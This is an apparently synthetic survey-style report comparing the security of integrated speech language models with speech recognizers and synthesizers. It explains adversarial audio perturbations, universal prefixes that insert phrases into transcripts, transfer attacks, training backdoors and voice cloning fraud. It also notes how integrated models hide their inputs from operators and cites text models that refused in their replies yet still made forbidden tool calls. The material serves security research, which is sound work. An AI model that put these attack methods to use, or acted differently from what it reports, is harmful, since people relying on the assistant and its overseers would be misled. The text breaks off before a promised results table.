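# Security of end-to-end speech language models compared with speech recognition and speech synthesis

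## Speech recognizers, synthesizers and integrated models

Speech recognition turns speech into text, and speech synthesis (text-to-speech, or TTS) turns text into speech. For years, voice assistants consisted of these two with language software in between. Since about 2023, developers have also built large language models (LLMs) that take in speech directly, without a transcript, and many of these also answer in speech. Researchers call them end-to-end speech LLMs, large audio-language models or spoken language models. This report uses "integrated speech model" for all of them.

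Researchers have attacked speech recognizers and synthesizers for much longer than integrated models. *Never Stop Speaking* (Cheng, Xiang and colleagues, August 2026), a paper on denial of service, claims that research on speech model security "mainly" concerns recognition or synthesis, and that denial of service against integrated models is "largely unexplored". Researchers who introduce a new attack have some reason to describe the field this way, and surveys from the same year differ. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack research as mature and the defenses as lagging. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) finds that end-to-end security studies of assistants that also operate tools and devices "remain limited", and supplements them with attacks on single components. Both surveys can be right,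 since there may be many attacks on models but few on finished products. Testing the claimed gap therefore means asking, for each component of an integrated model, which older attacks carry over, which attacks are new and what nobody has tried.

### One request, two designs

Suppose someone in a kitchen asks an assistant to move a dentist appointment to Friday. The speaker sounds tired, the radio is on, and the request lasts four seconds.

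A cascade handles this in stages, which *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) describes before presenting an integrated model of the same name. A wake word or a voice activity detector signals that somebody is speaking. A recognizer transcribes the speech. A text language model reads the transcript, may look up the calendar, and writes an answer, which a synthesizer reads aloud. The delays of the stages add up to several seconds, whereas people answer one another within a few hundred milliseconds. The transcript also omits the tiredness in the speaker's voice and, ideally, the sound of the radio. *TASTE2* (2026), which presents a newer speech model, attributes the loss of vocal cues to the interfaces between stages, which pass only text, so emotion, intonation and speaking rate cannot influence the language model.

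An integrated model has no such bottleneck. Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, reduce the many designs to a few functions. An audio encoder, Enc, turns the waveform x into a sequence of representations. An adapter, Adp, reshapes these to fit the inputs of the language model and often shortens the sequence, because speech takes far more steps than text for the same words. The language model, Seq, then generates its answer one token at a time. For a model that answers in text, each step is

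next token = Seq(Adp(Enc(x)), text so far)

where "text so far" includes any written instructions and the part of the answer already generated. If the model talks, a decoder turns its output back into a waveform. No component has to write down what the user said. The tiredness can reach the language model, and so can the radio.

The cascade remains in use, and Arora and colleagues call it a strong baseline for many tasks. It falls short when meaning depends on more than the words, as with sarcasm, and when a recognizer's mistake causes a larger one in a later stage.

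### Three ways into the language model

Wang and colleagues sort audio systems by the form in which sound reaches the language model. The most familiar form is text. Their example is ASTA, an assistant that runs a recognizer and a small language model on a local device and routes work between the device and the cloud. Défossez and colleagues estimate that English speech comes to three or four text tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, so the kitchen request reaches the model as about 12 to 16 tokens that anyone can read.

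Other models, such as Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, pass the encoder's vectors to the language model through a learned projection that maps them into its input space. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an audio encoder initialized from Whisper-large-v3, a publicly available speech recognizer. The software converts the waveform into a spectrogram, a table of how much energy each frequency band holds at each moment. The encoder then produces one vector for roughly every 40 milliseconds of sound, so the kitchen request becomes about 100 vectors. Each vector is a long list of real numbers that change smoothly as the waveform changes, so an attacker who knows the network can calculate which slight change in the sound will push the output in a chosen direction.

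The third route is a speech tokenizer, which replaces the sound with entries from a fixed codebook. These codes are discrete, like letters, but people cannot read them. Moshi's tokenizer, Mimi, produces 12.5 frames a second with eight codes per frame, so four seconds of speech become 50 frames and 400 codes. The first code in each frame is trained to carry mainly linguistic content, and the other seven carry the acoustic detail.

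Luo and colleagues see a trade-off between continuous vectors and discrete codes. Codes may discard acoustic cues that matter for safety, while vectors keep the nuances of the voice but leave more room for adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to a sound, computed to make a model err while people notice little or nothing. They present this trade-off as a consequence of the design. A tokenizer does not necessarily keep attackers out, because a perturbation can still get through by changing the code assigned to a frame.

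### What the model gives back

Qwen2-Audio is a speech-in text-out model that answers spoken questions in text. Cheng and colleagues include it among the "end-to-end" models they attack, so a model with that label takes speech directly as input but may output only text. A speech-to-speech model also generates the spoken answer. For example, the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that streams text and speech at the same time.

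Most speech-to-speech models take turns with the user. A full-duplex model keeps listening while it speaks, so it can react to interruptions and to short acknowledgments such as "I see". *MTR-DuplexBench* (2025), a benchmark for full-duplex models, calls the turn-taking kind half-duplex. The survey *From Turn-Taking to Synchronous Dialogue* (2025) describes two ways to make a model full-duplex. Some developers add a controller that decides whether an incoming sound is an interruption, an acknowledgment or noise. VITA-1.5, for instance, runs two copies of the model, which swap roles when the user interrupts. Others train the model itself to handle the timing. Moshi, for example, always listens and always generates sound, even if that sound is near-silence, and has no explicit boundaries between speakers' turns. An attacker therefore does not have to wait until the model is listening.

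Some talking models also generate text alongside their speech, and how they combine the two determines how much an overseer can read. SpeechGPT, an earlier model, writes its entire answer as text before it starts to speak, which is too slow for live conversation. Moshi uses a method that its designers call Inner Monologue. According to *RetroThinker* (2026), the model handles three streams in steps of 80 milliseconds: the user's audio, its own text and its own audio. At each step it predicts the text before the codes for the sound, which greatly improves the quality of what it says.

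The text stream covers only Moshi's own words. Défossez and colleagues left out a transcript of the user because real-time transcription would be difficult and an external recognizer would defeat the purpose of a speech-to-speech design. An operator who reads the stream can see what Moshi is about to say but has to guess what input it received. The stream guides the audio rather than transcribing it, so the two can differ. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the attacked models' text stayed close to normal while the audio filled with silence.

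### Where an attacker can act

An attacker could interfere at several points while the kitchen request is being processed, and at others before and after it. Wang and colleagues list attacks at stages including the microphone, memory, tools and training. The table lists the main points of attack alongside what an operator can read as text in each design.

| Point of attack | What an attacker could do | Readable in a cascade | Readable in an integrated model |
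|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Plant examples that teach the model a hidden trigger | Transcripts of the recordings | The same, where developers made transcripts |
| Sound in the room | Play speech or noise near the microphone | Whatever the recognizer wrote down | Nothing |
| Uploaded file | Alter the recording sample by sample | Whatever the recognizer wrote down | Nothing |
| Audio encoder or speech tokenizer | Shift the vectors or codes while the sound seems unchanged | The resulting transcript | Nothing; only vectors or codes |
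| Dialogue history and memory | Leave material that steers later turns | Earlier turns on both sides | Often only the model's own earlier words |
| Generated speech | Make the answer harmful or endless, or put it in another voice | The full answer, before synthesis | The model's text stream, if it has one |
| Tools | Set off an unwanted action | The tool call | The tool call |

Training is the stage furthest from the user. A backdoor is hidden behavior planted during training that a particular trigger sets off later. *GhostWord* (2026), a paper on backdoors in speech recognizers, notes that even for recognizers this research is recent and has dealt mostly with whole phrases. Training data is hard to inspect because there is so much of it. Moshi's first round of audio training used 7 million hours of readily available recordings, which would take one person about 800 years to play. Its developers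 transcribed all of it with Whisper, but a transcript would not show a trigger that is a tone or a manner of speaking.

An attacker who uploads an audio file controls every sample of it, while one who plays sound through a loudspeaker has to account for echoes, distance and the microphone. In an integrated model, both routes share a weakness that comes from an advertised feature. Chu and colleagues say that Qwen2-Audio can pick out and follow a spoken command in a clip that also contains background sounds and several people talking, without the user marking which part is the instruction. Recordings submitted for analysis, the user's spoken commands and sound from a nearby radio therefore all reach the model through the same input.

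Earlier turns of a conversation can also affect later ones. A cascade can store, search and delete them as text. An integrated model that keeps the user's earlier speech in its context stores it as vectors or codes, and an attack from the first minute may still be in the context in the third. Some assistants also carry notes from one session to the next. According to Wang and colleagues, researchers have studied the poisoning of such memories extensively in text agents but rarely in audio agents.

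Tool calls look much the same in both designs because calendars and door locks take structured commands, not sound. Reading these calls is useful because a model's reply is poor evidence of its actions. Wang and colleagues cite work on text models that refused a harmful request in their reply but made the forbidden tool call anyway.

The cascade gives its operator three texts that an integrated model may lack: a transcript of the user's speech as the system recognized it, a record of the earlier conversation, and the complete answer before anyone hears it. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Voice Agents* that intermediate outputs make errors easier to locate if someone can observe the stages, and that integrated models lose some of this visibility. They credit Moshi's text stream with restoring part of it.

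A cascade's transcript offers only limited protection. It records the recognizer's output, so an attack on the recognizer corrupts the record that an operator would check. A text filter may block a request for bomb-making instructions, but it would not normally block "unlock the back door", even if the user had asked about the weather. The transcript also does not show whether the words came from the owner or from the radio. An integrated model may form something close to a transcript in its inner layers, and there is evidence that some behave much like cascades. But a cascade's transcript is already available as text, so an ordinary filter can check it.

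### Terms for describing an attack

A threat model describes what an attacker knows, can access and wants. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output. Cheng and colleagues assume this level of access. The assumption is realistic for Moshi and Qwen2-Audio, whose weights anyone can download, but not for a commercial service that keeps its weights private. A black-box attacker can only send audio to the model and observe its output. Access can also be partial, because an otherwise closed model may contain a public encoder, which an attacker can study in full.

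Transfer means that an attack computed on one model also works on another. It is the usual way to turn a white-box attack into a black-box one, but it can work poorly. When Cheng and colleagues applied their perturbations to other models, 7 to 13% succeeded, compared with more than 80% on the model used to compute them.

An over-the-air attack is played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone, while a digital attack is submitted as a file. Results from one setting are weak evidence about the other. Wang and colleagues conclude that some perturbations survive lossy compression, but that over-the-air attacks still succeed inconsistently, depending on the room, the device and the distance.

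The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, and each study sets its own goal. For Cheng and colleagues an attempt succeeds when the output runs to the maximum length they allow. For a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give an answer its safety training should have refused, success means a forbidden answer, and a person or another model has to judge which answers qualify. Two papers can both report 80% and have nothing but the number in common. (Many papers abbreviate the rate as ASR, which also stands for automatic speech recognition. Cheng and colleagues use it for both.)

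Studies of perturbations usually also report how loud the added sound is, as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB). Decibels put a ratio on a logarithmic scale. For amplitudes the formula is

signal-to-noise ratio = 20 × log₁₀(amplitude of the speech ÷ amplitude of the perturbation)

If speech has an average amplitude of 0.1, on a scale where 1 is the most a file can hold, and a perturbation has an average amplitude of 0.001, the ratio is 100. Its base-10 logarithm is 2, and multiplying that by 20 gives 40 dB. A perturbation ten times as strong gives 20 dB, and one as strong as the speech gives 0 dB, so a higher figure means a quieter attack. Some authors invert the ratio and write −40 dB for the first case. The figure is an average over the recording, so 40 dB can describe a faint hiss under every word or a sharp click in a pause, although a listener will notice the click first.

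## Attacks on speech recognition

By 2017, researchers could send hidden commands to voice assistants, but they had to construct the sounds from scratch. It was much harder to alter an ordinary recording so that a recognizer would transcribe it as a different sentence. The leading method, Houdini, worked only when the two sentences sounded alike, and its developers concluded that speech recognizers were much harder to attack than image classifiers. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, then showed that an attacker could make a recognizer transcribe a recording as any sentence they chose.

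### Any recording, any sentence

Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech, an open-source recognizer, in Mozilla's version. DeepSpeech divides sound into 50 frames a second. For each frame it outputs a probability for every letter, for a space and for a blank symbol. To get text, the software merges repeated letters and drops the blanks, so the frames c, c, blank, a, t, t become "cat". Many other sequences of frames also become "cat", and the probability of the word is the sum of the probabilities of all of them. This gives a measure of how far the recognizer is from outputting a sentence t for a recording x:

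loss(x, t) = −log(probability of t given x)

Developers train the recognizer by adjusting its weights until this loss is low for correct transcripts. Carlini and Wagner left the weights alone and adjusted the recording, with a false transcript as t. They searched for a perturbation δ that would

minimize ‖δ‖² + c × loss(x + δ, t), with δ below a loudness limit

The first term grows with the energy of the added sound, and the second grows with the distance between the recognizer's output and the false transcript. The constant c sets their relative weight. Whenever the search succeeded, they lowered the loudness limit and searched again, until they could find no quieter sound that worked.

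The test used 100 recordings from Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of speech, with ten false transcripts picked at random for each. In all 1,000 attempts, DeepSpeech output the false transcript letter for letter. The perturbation's peak was on average 31 dB below the recording's, or about one thirty-fifth of its amplitude, but the 95% interval ran from 15 to 45 dB. At 15 dB the perturbation peaks at nearly a fifth of the speech's amplitude, which many listeners would notice.

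The same method made DeepSpeech transcribe clips of classical music as sentences, with perturbations about 20 dB below the music. Hiding speech was easier, and a perturbation more than 45 dB below the speech made DeepSpeech output nothing. Carlini and Wagner think this ease of hiding speech partly explains why long recordings were easier to attack than short ones, since an attacker can keep the sounds that fit the target sentence and silence the rest.

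The attack was also fragile. Random noise too faint to disturb the transcription of ordinary speech could break it. Carlini and Wagner could make a perturbation survive such noise, but only by making it about 10 dB louder, or three times the amplitude. To survive MP3 compression, it had to be about 15 dB louder. The attack failed when the audio was played through a loudspeaker, and they concluded that it posed a limited threat in practice. They left open whether such attacks could work over the air, whether one perturbation could work on all recordings, and whether one could transfer to another recognizer.

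### Hiding the sound and surviving the room

A loudness limit is a poor guide to what people notice, because hearing is more sensitive at some frequencies than at others and a loud sound masks quieter ones close to it in pitch. In 2019 Schönherr and colleagues, and separately Qin and colleagues, used these properties of hearing to hide perturbations. *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) explains in its review of earlier attacks that the attacker shapes the added noise to stay under the masking threshold, the level at which a listener would begin to hear it behind the speech. The noise can be fairly strong where the speech is loud but must be quieter in the pauses.

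Playing an attack aloud in a room also distorts it. The room adds echoes and other sounds, and loudspeakers and microphones weaken very high and very low frequencies. Attackers cannot know these effects exactly, so they usually simulate many of them during the search and minimize the average loss over all the simulations, which makes the result less dependent on any particular room. CommanderSong (Yuan et al., 2018), which hid commands in songs, and a 2019 attack by Yakura and Sakuma both worked through a loudspeaker.

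Making a perturbation hard to hear conflicts with making it work over the air, because it usually has to be louder to remain effective when played in a room. Qin and colleagues pursued both aims in one attack. In their comparison of earlier work, Liu, Innuganti and Yan describe that attack as hard to hear but do not count it as an over-the-air attack.

In DolphinAttack (2017), Zhang and colleagues sent spoken commands at ultrasonic frequencies, which people cannot hear. Imperfections in a microphone's electronics shift part of such a signal back into the range of speech, and the recognizer then transcribes it correctly. Carlini and Wagner noted that these commands worked over the air when their own adversarial perturbations did not. The attacker needs special equipment but no knowledge of the recognizer, because the weakness is in the microphone. Replacing the recognizer with an end-to-end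 model should therefore make little difference to this attack.

### One sound for many recordings

Carlini and Wagner took about an hour to compute a single perturbation, or a few minutes each when they computed them in batches. An attacker can wait that long for an uploaded file, but cannot use this method against someone who is still speaking, because the attacker does not yet know what the person will say.

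A universal perturbation is an added sound that works on recordings the attacker has never encountered. Neekhara and colleagues computed such perturbations for speech in 2019, and Lu and colleagues extended them in 2021 to force chosen transcripts from several kinds of recognizer. In both attacks, the added sound had to cover the entire utterance. AdvPulse (2020), by Li and colleagues, needed less than a second of sound, played at any moment. But they tested it on systems that identify speakers or choose among ten commands, and attacking those is much easier than controlling a transcript that could contain any words.

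OpenAI's Whisper, a recognizer trained on 680,000 hours of speech, is easier to attack than DeepSpeech, which transcribes each frame more or less separately. Whisper's encoder turns the recording into vectors, and its decoder then generates the transcript one token at a time. Each token depends on the vectors and the earlier tokens, so an early mistake can affect the rest of the transcript. The decoder also generates a token that ends the transcript.

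Olivier and Raj showed in 2023 that Whisper copes well with ordinary noise but fails under perturbations 35 to 45 dB quieter than the speech. These perturbations could ruin the transcript or make Whisper output a chosen sentence, but each worked on only one recording. In 2024 Raina and colleagues found a universal 0.64-second sound that has the effect of the end token. Adding it before a recording made Whisper output nothing in more than 97% of cases. Raina and Gales then used a similar sound to make Whisper translate when it was instructed to transcribe. All of these experiments used audio files, and each reusable sound served a single purpose.

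Liu, Innuganti and Yan combined the separate advances in October 2026. Their attack is a short sound, a prefix, that comes before the speech or in a pause. They compute it in advance, with access to the recognizer's weights, by minimizing the average loss over many training recordings:

minimize the average over x of loss(p followed by x, desired output for x)

Here p is the prefix, and the desired output depends on the attacker's aim. In the "prompted" version, it is a chosen phrase followed by the correct transcript of the victim's speech. In the "targeted" version, it is only a chosen sentence, so the recognizer has to stop before it reaches the victim's words. The untargeted version has no desired output and pushes the encoder's vectors as far as possible from their normal values.

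The prompted version made the transcript begin with the chosen phrase in 97.6% of attempts, on average, across 13 open recognizers. On Whisper-base, one of the smaller Whisper models, a one-second prefix worked 99% of the time, a half-second prefix 45% of the time and a quarter-second prefix almost never.

Results for the other two versions cover only eight of the 13 recognizers, and all eight have a decoder like Whisper's. Liu, Innuganti and Yan report an average success rate of 93.4% for the targeted version, but their figures for the individual models average 94.4%. They count an attack as successful only when the entire transcript matches the target, which is as strict as Carlini and Wagner's rule.

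For untargeted attacks they use the word error rate, the standard measure in speech recognition:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words actually spoken

If someone says "unlock the back door" and the recognizer outputs "unlock the black door please", it has made two errors, one wrong word and one extra word, in four spoken words, so the error rate is 50%. An empty transcript has an error rate of 100%, and a long invented one can exceed that. With the untargeted prefix, the error rate averaged about 118%. It was close to 100% on the Whisper models, and 151% and 181% on the two others.

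Liu, Innuganti and Yan tested untargeted prefixes on Whisper-large-v3-turbo. A prefix designed to disturb the encoder's vectors produced an error rate of 101%, compared with 8% for one designed to disturb the output tokens. The result is also relevant to integrated models whose encoders derive from Whisper, such as Qwen2-Audio.

### The prefix in a room

Liu, Innuganti and Yan played prefixes through a portable loudspeaker in an office, a studio apartment and a car. To make the prefixes less conspicuous, they started from a phone notification or a car horn and limited how much they altered it. The average success rate was 91.5% for the prompted version and 89.5% for the targeted one. Noise lowered the success rate. In a moving car, the targeted prefix worked in 73% of attempts on the one recognizer they tested there. They also tested the attack on five people speaking freely to a laptop and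 report that it remained effective.

Two details make the threat seem smaller. The indoor tests placed the loudspeaker 20 cm from the victim's laptop for the prompted version and 10 cm for the targeted one, and an attacker who can get a device that close to the microphone has other options. The prefixes were also imperfectly disguised. Twenty listeners who did not know that any clips were manipulated rated them between 2.4 and 2.9 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.1 for real environmental sounds.

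The effects on systems that use the transcript are easier to demonstrate. One case study used a voice assistant built as a cascade of Whisper, a Llama language model and a synthesizer. When the victim asked for the capital of the United States, the prefix inserted a phrase asking for a wrong answer, and the assistant answered Albuquerque. In another case study, a note-taking program recorded that next week's meeting was cancelled, although no participant had said so.

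Zoom was also transcribing the first conversation, and its transcript contained only the victim's question. Liu, Innuganti and Yan take this as evidence that the prefix does not sound like a spoken command. It also shows that the attack did not work on a second recognizer. The inserted phrase was visible in the attacked assistant's own log.

Their comparison of earlier attacks, shortened here, shows how the properties came to be combined. They made it to highlight their own contribution, and a "yes" in the last column can cover very different rooms and distances.

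| Attack | One sound for many recordings | Needs no exact timing | Tested over the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2018 | No | No | No |
| CommanderSong, 2018 | No | No | Yes |
| Yakura and Sakuma, 2019 | No | No | Yes |
| Qin and colleagues, 2019 | No | No | No |
| Neekhara and colleagues, 2019 | Yes | No | No |
| AdvPulse, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Olivier and Raj, 2023 | No | No | No |
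| Raina and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### From one recognizer to another

Nearly all of these attacks were white-box, so an attacker without access to a commercial service's model would have to develop the attack on another model and rely on it transferring. In a 2021 systematization of the research, Abdullah and colleagues found that targeted attacks transferred poorly between speech recognizers, although attacks on image classifiers had often transferred.

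Targeted attacks are harder on speech recognizers than on image classifiers, partly because they have to produce an entire false transcript rather than change one label. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, give this extra constraint as a reason for studying untargeted attacks. They also say that transfer between recognizers depends heavily on architecture. DeepSpeech and Whisper, for instance, process sound and produce text differently.

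Carlini and Wagner tested only one recognizer, DeepSpeech, but their results suggest a further reason: a perturbation that produces a chosen sentence probably fits the details of one network closely. In image classifiers, a single step in the direction of the gradient is often enough to cause a chosen error, because the network behaves almost linearly near the original image. On DeepSpeech, a single step could cause errors, but producing a chosen sentence took thousands of small steps. Random noise also broke the perturbation easily, which suggests the same close fit.

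Attacks can lose some of their effect even when transferred between recognizers that differ only by chance in training. Nafez and colleagues trained pairs of recognizers on the same data with the same procedure, changing only the random seed. Perturbations computed on one recognizer and applied to the second produced word error rates 8 to 9 percentage points lower than perturbations computed directly on the second. The attacks were untargeted and the models had a built-in defense, so the result is weak evidence about targeted attacks, where a single wrong word counts as failure.

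Attacks that aim only to cause errors carry over to other recognizers much more easily. *Audio Adversarial Examples: Attacks Using Vocal Masks* (2021) reports tests of added "vocal masks" on five recognizers and on people. At the setting the paper favors, the word error rate rose from 13% to 35% for DeepSpeech and from 35% to 68% for CMU Sphinx, but only from 7% to 10% for people. The masks had little effect on a third recognizer, Julius, whose error rate rose from 76% to 78%.

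### Private models with public parents

Many organizations download a public speech recognizer, fine-tune it (train it further) on their own recordings and keep the result private. They may assume that nobody else can compute an attack on the fine-tuned model without its weights. In October 2026, Nafez and colleagues tested this assumption by computing perturbations on a public recognizer and applying them to models fine-tuned from it, without querying those models.

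The researchers fine-tuned four recognizers, two of them versions of Whisper, on about 30 hours of speech each in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The perturbations had a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 27 dB. The fine-tuned models had an average word error rate of 16.4% on clean recordings and 92.6% under attack. Fine-tuning two of the models on more private data, up to 1,000 hours of Polish speech, lowered the error rate under attack by only 4 or 5 points, and it stayed near 82%.

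The kind of error depended on the architecture. Recognizers that produce output frame by frame broke words into misspelled fragments. Whisper sometimes produced fluent text unrelated to the recording. In one example, it transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a train that arrived ten minutes late as a subtitle credit and a thank-you for watching, which would give a reader no sign that anything was wrong with the audio.

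Nafez and colleagues do not overturn the 2021 finding, because they computed a new perturbation for every recording, submitted the recordings as files and did not test targeted attacks. They did find that an attack transfers more easily between models with a common ancestor, which also matters for integrated models built from public parts.

### Speech translation between recognition and integrated models

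Modern speech translation systems take speech in one language and generate text in another without a separate recognizer, and some also generate speech. They predict one token at a time, as Whisper and integrated speech models do. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) state in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* that this token-by-token prediction makes existing attacks on end-to-end recognizers ineffective against speech translation systems.

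That claim is probably too broad. Whisper also predicts one token at a time, and Olivier and Raj had forced chosen sentences out of it two years earlier. Liu, Wu and colleagues themselves kept most of the older approach, including access to the weights, a gradient search and a limit on loudness. They replaced the loss. Instead of summing over all the ways in which frames could spell a sentence, their loss considers each token of the desired translation in turn:

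loss = sum over languages and tokens of −log(probability of the desired token, given the sound and the tokens before it)

Their main addition is the sum over languages. The attacker wants the output to have a particular meaning whether the audience reads English or Mandarin, so the search targets translations of the same sentence into several languages at once. The researchers also adapted the sentence to the model by having the model translate it back and forth between languages and using the most frequent wording as the new target.

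Researchers attacked four versions of Seamless, Meta's family of translation models, and Nvidia's Canary. The target outputs were five hostile sentences, such as "Shame on you." The recordings came from two speakers in each of six languages. Seamless's spoken translation depends on features that the model computes while generating text, so the researchers targeted only the text.

The language of the original recording made little difference to success, but the language of the translation mattered more. Perturbations computed for more languages also worked better in languages that were not used to compute them. Liu, Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because Seamless represents meaning in an internal space shared across languages. If they are right, the attack targets a meaning, whereas Carlini and Wagner's targeted a string of letters. An integrated model acts on the meaning of a request,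 so it could be open to the same kind of attack. The results cover only transfer between languages within one model and do not show that the perturbations would work on a different model.

Their other method uses music instead of speech. The researchers noticed that translation models turn instrumental music into definite sentences, so they adjusted the inputs of a music generator until the target model translated its music as the sentence they wanted. The music can be as loud as any other music because listeners have no original recording to compare it with. An attacker can also use the same piece repeatedly. For attacks over the air, the researchers simulated echoes and overlapping speech while generating the music.

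Success was harder to define than in recognition. "You should be ashamed of yourself" shares few words with "Shame on you", so its word error rate would be high, but an attacker would accept either. Liu, Wu and colleagues used one program to score how similar two sentences are in meaning and another to score whether one implies the other. For each target, they had ChatGPT write six paraphrases and used the lowest score among them as the threshold for success. The rule is reasonable, but it makes the success rate depend on how loose ChatGPT's loosest paraphrase is.

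### Common measures and attackers who know the defense

Success is harder to judge in jailbreak studies of integrated models than in attacks on a recognizer, which has one correct output. Carlini and Wagner in 2018 and Liu, Innuganti and Yan in 2026 could therefore apply nearly the same test of success to very different systems. Recognition researchers also use shared datasets and models. Nafez and colleagues used a later release of the Common Voice collection from which Carlini and Wagner had drawn their recordings, and several groups have attacked the same Whisper models. Physical tests of recognizers also have a longer history than those of integrated models, and they use rooms, distances and noise levels that others can try to reproduce.

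Researchers have also tested defenses for speech recognizers against attackers who know how the defenses work, which is called adaptive evaluation. A defense may stop the attack it was designed for but fail once the attacker adjusts. Nafez and colleagues studied this problem with a defense that fine-tunes a recognizer on two kinds of perturbations. The first kind is computed on the public model the recognizer was derived from, as an outsider's would be, and the second is computed with both models. Across all their tests, the defense lowered the word error rate under attack from 92.6% to 27.8%, but raised the error rate on clean recordings from 16.4% to 18.9%. Ordinary adversarial training, which uses perturbations computed on the model being trained, lowered the rate under attack only to 42.8%.

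Nafez and colleagues then gave the attacker a full description of the defense, but not the private model or its data. This adaptive attacker trains a stand-in model with the same defense on other recordings and computes perturbations on the stand-in. Across six combinations of model and language, the defended models' error rate averaged 24.0% under the simple attack and 43.1% under the adaptive one. With ordinary adversarial training, the averages were 37.6% and 45.0%. The new defense's lead therefore shrank from almost 14 points to about 2, and since the researchers report no error bars, the remaining difference could be chance. When they computed perturbations on the defended models themselves, in four of the combinations, the error rate rose to between 54.5% and 61%.

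## Attacks on speech synthesis and misuse of its output

Unlike a speech recognizer, a synthesizer can cause harm without failing, for example by reading a fraudster's script in a company director's voice. Most security research on synthesis is about this kind of misuse, and much less is about attacks on the synthesizer itself. In *TTSlow*, Gao, Chen and colleagues report a notable lack of research on how well synthesizers withstand adversarial attacks of any kind. The older literature on synthesis is therefore less far ahead of the literature on end-to-end models than its size suggests.

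### Cloning a voice from a few seconds

To copy a person's voice, some synthesizers need further training on a few minutes of that person's speech, while zero-shot systems need only one short recording. In many zero-shot systems, an encoder reduces the recording to a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice. The synthesizer then uses the embedding to generate speech in that voice from any text the user types. Voice conversion uses the same kind of embedding but starts from a recording of someone else, keeping the words and changing the voice.

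Newer synthesizers contain a language model and a speech tokenizer, as many speech-to-speech models do. Some of these synthesizers have no separate speaker embedding and copy the voice directly from an example recording.

*RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open voice cloning systems. The copies improved quickly as the voice sample grew from a few seconds to about 8 to 12 seconds, and more slowly after that. Background noise in the sample made the copies much worse, and long texts led to more wrong or missing words, but a fraudster with a clean voice message and a short script avoids both problems.

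*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) lists several reported frauds. In 2019, fraudsters used a cloned voice to persuade a British energy executive to send €220,000 to a fake supplier, and in 2020 thieves took about $35 million from a bank in the United Arab Emirates. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call with fake executives. The 2020 fraud also used forged emails and the 2024 fraud used fake video, so these two sums do not show how convincing the voices alone were.

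### Voice authentication and fake-speech detection

Some banks and phone services use the voice as a password. The customer records a few samples, and the system stores an embedding of them. When somebody calls, it compares the new embedding with the stored one:

accept the caller if similarity(new embedding, stored embedding) ≥ threshold

The similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. The test measures how alike two voices are, so a good clone can pass it. In the 1990s, even a recording of the customer defeated early systems. Developers therefore added detectors for replayed or synthetic speech. Attackers responded by adding adversarial perturbations to cloned speech, computed to get it past both the voice check and the detector. According to Kamel and colleagues, existing defenses against adversarial perturbations often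 fail under realistic conditions.

Detectors also often miss fake speech that nobody has altered to deceive them. In *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested AASIST2, which led a public ranking of detectors, on speech from GPT-4o-mini-audio, an OpenAI model that generates speech itself. They also tested it on speech from a cascade of a small text-only OpenAI model and the synthesizer CosyVoice 2. AASIST2 recognized at most 25% of GPT-4o-mini-audio's speech as fake, and at most 70% of the cascade's.

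They also report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector misclassifies real and fake speech at the same rate. A perfect detector scores 0%, and random guessing scores 50%. AASIST2 scored over 75% on GPT-4o-mini-audio and over 55% on the cascade, so it tended to rate the generated speech as more genuine than the human recordings. The human recordings were audiobook readings, and differences in recording quality may explain part of this result. The test also used only one detector and a small set of sentences. Still, it shows that a top-ranked detector may not work well on speech from an unfamiliar generator.

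Chen and colleagues attribute the gap between the two sources to the higher quality of the first model's voice. If that holds for other models, the move from cascades to integrated models will make fake speech harder to detect.

*Challenges in Protection against Deepfakes in Speech*, a June 2026 overview by Pal, Juvela and colleagues, describes detection as of limited use against determined attackers, because synthetic speech keeps getting closer to real speech and detectors need constant updating. It cites a benchmark in which the hardest fakes to detect came from synthesizers based on speech codes or on diffusion, which generates sound by gradually removing noise. Watermarks help where the synthesizer's provider cooperates, but they often fail after modern neural processing.

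### Recordings that resist cloning

A speaker can also try to prevent the cloning. Protective perturbations use the technique of the attacks on recognizers for the benefit of the person recorded. The speaker adds a small sound δ to a recording x before publishing it, so that for a cloning system M

voice heard in x + δ ≈ voice heard in x, but voice heard in M(x + δ) ≠ voice heard in x

AntiFake (2023), by Yu and colleagues, computes the perturbation δ against several speaker encoders at once, because the speaker does not know which synthesis system a fraudster will use.

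Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *E2E-VGuard*, extended this protection to synthesizers built on language models. They also exploited a step that earlier work had ignored. Commercial cloning services usually accept audio alone and transcribe it with a speech recognizer before training on the voice. If the recognizer gets the words wrong, the synthesizer learns to match sounds with the wrong text. E2E-VGuard therefore searches for a perturbation that minimizes

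transcription loss + a × voice loss + b × audibility loss

where a and b are fixed weights. The transcription loss falls as a recognizer's output approaches a chosen false sentence, as in Carlini and Wagner's attack. The voice loss falls as the protected recording moves away from the original speaker, according to several encoders and a standard set of acoustic measurements. The audibility loss penalizes sound above the masking threshold. In a "targeted" version, the search moves the voice toward a particular, very different speaker.

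The researchers tested 16 open synthesizers and three commercial services. The table shows their average results for the untargeted version on the open systems. Similarity compares the cloned voice with the real one, and the word error rate measures how accurately a recognizer transcribed the cloned speech.

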